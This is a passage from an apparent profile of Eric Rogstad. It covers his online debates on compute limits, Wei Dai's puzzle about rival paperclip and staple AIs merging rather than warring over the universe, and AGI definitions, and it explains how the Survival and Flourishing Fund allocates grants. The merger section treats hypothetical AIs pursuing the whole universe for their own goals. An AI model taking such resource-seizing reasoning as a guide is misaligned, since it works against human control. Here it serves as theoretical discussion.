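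The correction is sound for raw computing power, but the post's preferred measure also counts better algorithms. If a major innovation halves the computing needed to reach a given score, a run that uses it counts double. Algorithmic improvements of only about 12% a year would use up the whole margin over Moore's law. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano guessed that a year of software progress was equivalent to about a doubling of hardware. That is 0.3 OOM, more than the entire allowance. If all of it counted, developers would have to shrink their training runs every year, and Rogstad's original worry would apply even more strongly.

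Lukas Gloor, another commenter, questioned whether avoiding an overhang should be a condition. He suggested that the computing power needed for transformative AI might be close to what already existed. If so, stopping rule-breakers from exploiting an overhang could be easier than solving alignment in a very short time. Rogstad admitted that he might have made a different mistake by treating Moore's law as a ceiling, since AI might help design and manufacture better chips. He still saw some merit in closing the gap slowly.

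Gloor's objection seems right if the alternative is a very short deadline, but it depends on enforcement, and there is now far more computing power to police. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the largest training systems grow about 3.55 times a year. It projected that a single site in 2026 would have enough chips for a run of about 4 × 10^27 operations. The limit for 2026 is 6.3 × 10^24, over 600 times lower, and a run of that size would not be allowed until 2040.

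### When an AI should merge with its rival

The last of the four exchanges concerns Wei Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), a puzzle about AIs that would rather combine than fight. One AI wants only to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips, and another wants the same for staples. At most one can succeed, and both would fail if, for instance, they destroyed each other in a war. They could instead hand everything to a new AI whose utility function is the sum of theirs, but it would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed and ignore the other. Dai concluded that the disadvantaged AI should refuse unless the merger gave it close to a 50% chance of success.

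Rogstad asked why the threshold had to be 50%. He thought it should depend on how likely the AI was to win a war, and wondered whether Dai was assuming that the two AIs were about equally powerful. The commenter Slider replied that the merger is "first past the post", so if staples have a 51% chance and paperclips 49%, the new AI will work entirely on staples.

Suppose the paperclip AI has a 30% chance of winning a war, the staple AI has a 60% chance, and there is a 10% chance that both lose. After a peaceful merger, the new AI would have a 95% chance of success if it pursued paperclips and 96% if it pursued staples. If it weighs the two goals equally, it will always choose staples. The paperclip AI's chances would then fall from 30% to zero, so it refuses to merge. If paperclips get slightly more weight, the new AI will always choose paperclips, and the staple AI refuses.

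Another commenter suggested that the AIs first flip a coin they both trust and then build an AI with the winner's goal. With a coin weighted 35% towards paperclips, the paperclip AI has a 33% chance of success (0.35 × 0.95) and the staple AI has a 62% chance (0.65 × 0.96). Both do better than in a war. The same is true for any weight between about 32% and 37%, because peace avoids the outcome in which both lose.

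Rogstad changed his mind after Slider's reply. He reasoned that an AI with a 30% chance of winning a war needs just over a 30% chance that the merged AI will choose its goal, which happens only if that goal turns out to be the more achievable one. He decided that this amounted to Dai's "close to 50%". He seems to have conceded too much, since the AI in his own reconstruction still agrees to merge at just over 30%. Slider had explained why the losing goal gets nothing, but the 50% figure makes most sense if the AIs are evenly matched, as Rogstad had first suspected.

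Dai found the same problem with beliefs. In the example, two AIs find a locked safe whose contents each values at 3 units, and trying a combination uses up the equivalent of 2. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination, so on its own it would expect 2.7 units from trying that one and go ahead. A merged AI that averages their beliefs gives each combination a 45% chance, expects only 1.35 units and tries neither. The original AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge. Dai concluded that standard decision theory suits individuals better than groups. The fund Rogstad advises also has to combine people's conflicting judgements when it divides up donors' money.

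### Undefined terms and a failed forecast

In many of his other comments, Rogstad tries to pin down exactly what someone is claiming. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he objected when someone wrote that the movement's leaders had known about the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The article in question reported only warnings that FTX's founder was shady, which don't amount to knowledge of the fraud.

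Out of the same concern, Rogstad called it a "pet peeve" that people so often used the term "AGI" without defining it. He argued that language models already qualified under the broadest definition, so anyone who meant to exclude them was relying on unstated assumptions. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong regular, replied with a definition that excludes them. He uses "AGI" for a system that could eventually develop far-future technology without significant human help. Steven Byrnes, who had disagreed with Rogstad about whether agency is separable from intelligence, agreed that using the term without defining it had become a bigger problem.

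Rogstad also made a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong. He liked Tesla's shares and wrote that its revenue growth, which had averaged 50% a year for nine years, "shows no signs of stopping". A commenter, Bernhard, said he would be amazed if that growth lasted even one more year. Rogstad answered that two new factories had barely started production and that Tesla's profit margins left it room to cut prices if demand weakened. Bernhard thought Tesla could build the cars but not sell them all, and he also predicted a terrible recession.

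Eleven months later, in 2023, Rogstad returned to the thread before the year ended. He wrote that Bernhard had been "more right than I expected". Tesla had cut prices a good deal, which reduced its margins, and would still miss the 50% target. He quoted an investor who put that year's growth in the number of cars at 37%. The recession never came, so Tesla missed the target in better conditions than Bernhard had expected.

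## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: Rogstad's role and how the money is allocated

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a website that organises donations, not as a grantmaking entity. It collects applications, recruits people to judge them and works out how much each applicant should get. A donor then pays. In the main rounds of 2024 and 2025 the only donor was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who co-founded Skype.

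In its *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) said its goal was to support organisations that improve humanity's long-term prospects, and that it expected to distribute $2.5 million to $3 million. The totals in SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* rise from about $2 million in the last quarter of 2019 to about $42 million in 2023, including $9.6 million from a separate programme called Lightspeed Grants. Much of the money goes to work on AI risk.

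Tallinn has interests on more than one side of that subject. Anthropic is one of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was the lead investor in its Series A, an early funding round. *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that he called for a moratorium on developing frontier models in December 2026.

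### What an Advisor does

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has two Advisors, Rogstad and the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. SFF says both join Tallinn in the discussions of its Initiative Committee, which makes grants without taking applications. Two to five anonymous members vote on each grant. By this description, Rogstad can argue for or against a grant but doesn't vote on it. Tallinn and Critch wrote the committee's priorities, with comments from people SFF doesn't name.

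Advisors also have some influence over grants that people apply for. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Tallinn or an Advisor chooses the "Speculators", who hand out quick early grants and so largely decide which applications go forward. Advisors may also read the applications. SFF doesn't say whether Rogstad has chosen any Speculators.

Recommenders, who evaluate applications in a full round, have a different job. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six of them, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine. Rogstad is not on either list, nor is he one of the three who went public after the second round of 2021. But each of those rounds also had anonymous Recommenders, and SFF has run many other rounds, so he may still have served as one.

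### How the S-Process divides the money

SFF calls its main method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Each Recommender begins by estimating how much good another dollar would do for each applicant, given how much that applicant has already received. The estimates usually fall as the amount rises, because a group spends its first money on its best ideas. In 2021 Recommenders drew the estimates for each applicant as a curve with three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between.

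The Recommenders then meet to discuss their disagreements and revise their figures. In the version that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes, they pick topics by approval voting, where each person can vote for any number of topics. The donor separately states how far to defer to each Recommender. Finally, the software simulates the spending by giving the Recommenders turns. On each turn, it assigns a small sum to the applicant that Recommender thinks would make best use of the next dollar, given what everyone has assigned so far.

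Suppose Tallinn has $100,000 to give, and a laboratory, a policy group and a newsletter have applied. Two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, score the value of the first dollar to each applicant. Ana's scores are 10 for the laboratory, 6 for the policy group and 0 for the newsletter. Ben's are 0 for the laboratory, 9 for the policy group and 6 for the newsletter. Each score falls by one point for every $10,000 the applicant receives, until it reaches zero.

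If Tallinn defers to them equally, each directs $50,000. Ben's first $30,000 goes to the policy group, which lowers its score from 9 to 6, level with the newsletter. He splits his other $20,000 evenly between them. Ana would give the policy group something if nobody else did, but Ben's $40,000 has cut her score for it from 6 to 2. The laboratory still scores 5 after receiving all her money, so she gives the policy group nothing.

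Suppose Tallinn trusts Ana more and puts $80,000 through her and $20,000 through Ben. Ben gives everything to the policy group, because its score never falls below the newsletter's. Ana gives $70,000 to the laboratory and $10,000 to the policy group, and she then scores both at 3. The newsletter gets nothing, although neither Recommender has changed their mind about it.

| Applicant | Equal trust | Ana trusted with 80% | Average of both Recommenders' scores |
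|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Laboratory | $50,000 | $70,000 | $46,000 |
| Policy group | $40,000 | $30,000 | $48,000 |
| Newsletter | $10,000 | $0 | $6,000 |

The last column shows the result if the software averages the scores before allocating the whole $100,000. The policy group does best because it is the only applicant that both Recommenders like. Taking turns favours the laboratory, which one of them loves and the other would not fund. SFF wants this effect, and says the process generally favours things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", so the results don't represent the group's average opinion. Since 2024 it has included a "synthetic mean Recommender", a simulated participant that works from averaged scores, but this accounted for only about a tenth of the 2025 recommendations.

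Ana can't win more for the laboratory by doubling all her scores, since the software only compares her scores with each other. But an applicant can get more money by having bigger plans. Suppose Ben still values the newsletter's first dollar as much as before, but thinks the newsletter could use only $20,000 in total instead of $60,000. Its score then falls three times as fast, and with equal trust it receives $5,000 instead of $10,000. Recommenders who notice this problem can bend the curve to correct for it.

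A Recommender could also game the process by giving a favourite applicant a low score and counting on someone else to fund it. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-Process, thinks the donor should watch for this. He considers it very useful that the donor decides last and can still withdraw after seeing the reasoning and the grants that would result.

The donor isn't bound by the S-Process's recommendations, so the process is more like advice to a rich person than a committee with a budget. In 2023 the process recommended $223,000 for a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already decided on his own to give the group $1 million.

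### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

Twelve Recommenders took part in 2025, six in the Main Track and three each in the Fairness and Freedom Tracks. In its announcements, SFF describes the fairness theme as using AI to empower the disempowered, and the freedom theme as avoiding concentrations of authority. The round's recommendations totaled $34.33 million, well above SFF's estimate of $10 million to $20 million.

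The individual Recommenders affected the allocation more than the tracks did. SFF had expected the Freedom Track's Recommenders to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed $13.99 million, or about $4.7 million each. The Main Track averaged about $2.5 million per person and the Fairness Track $0.6 million. Only $1.11 million of the total went to applications aimed solely at freedom, so the Freedom Track's Recommenders must have directed most of their money to other applications. SFF doesn't say how far Tallinn deferred to each person, but a gap this wide suggests that he relied much more heavily on some than on others.

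The largest recommendation was $2.035 million for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. MIRI, Yudkowsky's employer, was recommended for $1.607 million. Two of its leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were Recommenders in the Main Track, but only $46,000 of MIRI's total came from that track, and the other $1.561 million came from the Freedom Track. In the second round of 2021, Recommenders with a conflict of interest could answer questions about an applicant but couldn't fund it. If that rule still applied, Bourgon and Soares couldn't fund MIRI. The other four Main Track Recommenders may have thought little of MIRI, or they may have left it to the Freedom Track, much as Ana left the policy group to Ben.

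About $9.7 million of the 2025 total was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if a group raises money from other donors. SFF introduced them that year, partly to make the groups less dependent on a single funder. Most of the money recommended for MIRI, $1.392 million, was in matching pledges.

For 2026, SFF estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million. It kept the three tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and "human self-enhancement and empowerment", which covers technologies that improve people's bodies and minds. Each new round has its own Recommenders and an estimated $2 million to $4 million. SFF planned to announce the main results in September and the new rounds' results by the end of November.

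### Quick grants that double as a filter

A full round takes six to eight months, so SFF introduced speculation grants in 2022 to get money out faster. According to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, about 20 volunteers, called Speculators, began with a combined budget of roughly $4 million. SFF says there are now about 40, with about $20 million between them. Most organisations receive the money within a month of a Speculator's approval.

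Speculators' budgets depend on how their grants are later valued in the S-Process, a mechanism SFF calls "impact futures". Speculators get more to spend when they back a group that the Recommenders also value, and end up with less if they keep backing groups that the Recommenders don't. This rewards them for finding good projects early, but it also gives them a reason to guess what the Recommenders will like instead of relying on their own judgment.

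The early grant normally counts towards the final amount. If the Recommenders settle on less than the group has already received, the group keeps the larger sum. In 2025, the Secure AI Project had $520,000 in speculation grants and a final recommendation of $383,000. Such overshoots totalled $0.59 million across the round.

Only applicants with a speculation grant are guaranteed a place in the full round, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. A Recommender can add others, but SFF says this is rare. A group that no Speculator will back is therefore unlikely to reach the Recommenders. This makes the power to appoint Speculators fairly important, and it is the clearest formal influence over applications that Rogstad's title gives him.

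### Grants without applications

The Initiative Committee, which began in 2024, approaches people and organisations itself. It doesn't accept proposals, and it warns that it won't normally reply to emails.

SFF lists 28 grants and gifts by the committee for 2024, totaling about $16.6 million. Two entries are identical, each for $100,000 to Jacob Lagerros for work on hardware controls for AI chips. If one is a duplicate, the total is $100,000 lower. The committee handled nearly as much as that year's main S-Process round, which recommended $19.01 million.

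Almost a quarter of the committee's money, $4 million, went to MILA, an AI research institute in Montreal, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, received $1.72 million in general support and another $200,000 for work on chips. The Signal Foundation, which develops the private messaging app Signal, received $1 million. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who served as a Recommender in 2024 and 2025, received an unconditional gift of $200,000.

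SFF publishes much less about the committee's grants than about S-Process grants. For an S-Process grant, it publishes how much each track recommended and names the Recommenders who consent. For a committee grant, it gives the recipient, the amount and a purpose that is often just "general support". The voters are anonymous and SFF publishes no vote counts, so readers can't tell which grants Rogstad argued for, or whether he opposed any.

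A small committee can fund people who would never fill in a form, and anonymous voters can turn down a friend without damaging the friendship. But outsiders can't judge whether the committee uses that freedom well.

### Habryka's criticism

Habryka, who worked at Arbital and now runs Lightcone, also helped design the speculation grants. He says he is generally very proud of his work with SFF, but in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, who runs the charitable funding platform Manifund, he argued that SFF's managers were holding the system back. He described them as a small board made up of Critch, someone called Ethan and "Eric Rockstead".

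The "Rockstead" in the transcript is almost certainly Rogstad, the only Eric whom SFF names as an Advisor. Chen used AI to edit the transcript for readability and warns that the edits sometimes distort what a speaker meant, so the wording of the criticisms may not match exactly what was said.

Habryka criticized SFF as "risk averse and opinionated" about the grants it allows. His example was a recent policy that permanently bars any group from SFF funding if it appears to advocate violence, even through a joke told by a fictional character. He expected the rule to discourage a lot of harmless speech and give people a weapon in political disputes.

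Habryka also called the application extremely difficult and confusing, and said he had been trying for years to get it fixed. Chen, who had applied in the latest round, called it the most complicated he had ever seen. But two of Habryka's details don't match SFF's published rules for 2026. He objected that applicants must request a speculation grant separately, but SFF says the general form submits that request automatically. He also said SFF wants every Recommender to read every application, which he called "insane". SFF requires them only to skim each application that has received a speculation grant. His complaint is still partly valid, because skimming a few hundred applications is a lot of work.

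Habryka said SFF had suddenly blocked all speculation grants to advocacy organisations, after about 25 of them had been told to expect money. This finally pushed him to plan an alternative. He guessed that the block delayed between $3 million and $10 million, and he knew of one grant of $500,000. A group that has budgeted for a grant within weeks may not be able to wait months for the full round. If the block also removed groups' guaranteed place in that round, they would need a Recommender to add them.

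SFF does not appear to have answered Habryka publicly or given reasons for the block. The reason could be an ordinary legal one, since US law restricts how charities can spend money on politics, but that is a guess. If Habryka's account is right, even a good reason for the block would not explain why groups heard about the change so late.

Habryka has reasons both to hold back criticism of SFF and to make it. SFF recommended $1.311 million for Lightcone in 2025, on top of the committee's grants the year before, so he was criticising one of his own funders, which people rarely do lightly. But he was also promoting a competitor, and hoped to run a first round of about $10 million in August 2026 and then one every quarter, with Recommenders free to specialise and several donors taking part. His proposal keeps the core of the S-Process, so he objects mostly to how SFF runs it. He blames the managers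 as a group and doesn't attribute the block, or any other particular decision, to Rogstad.
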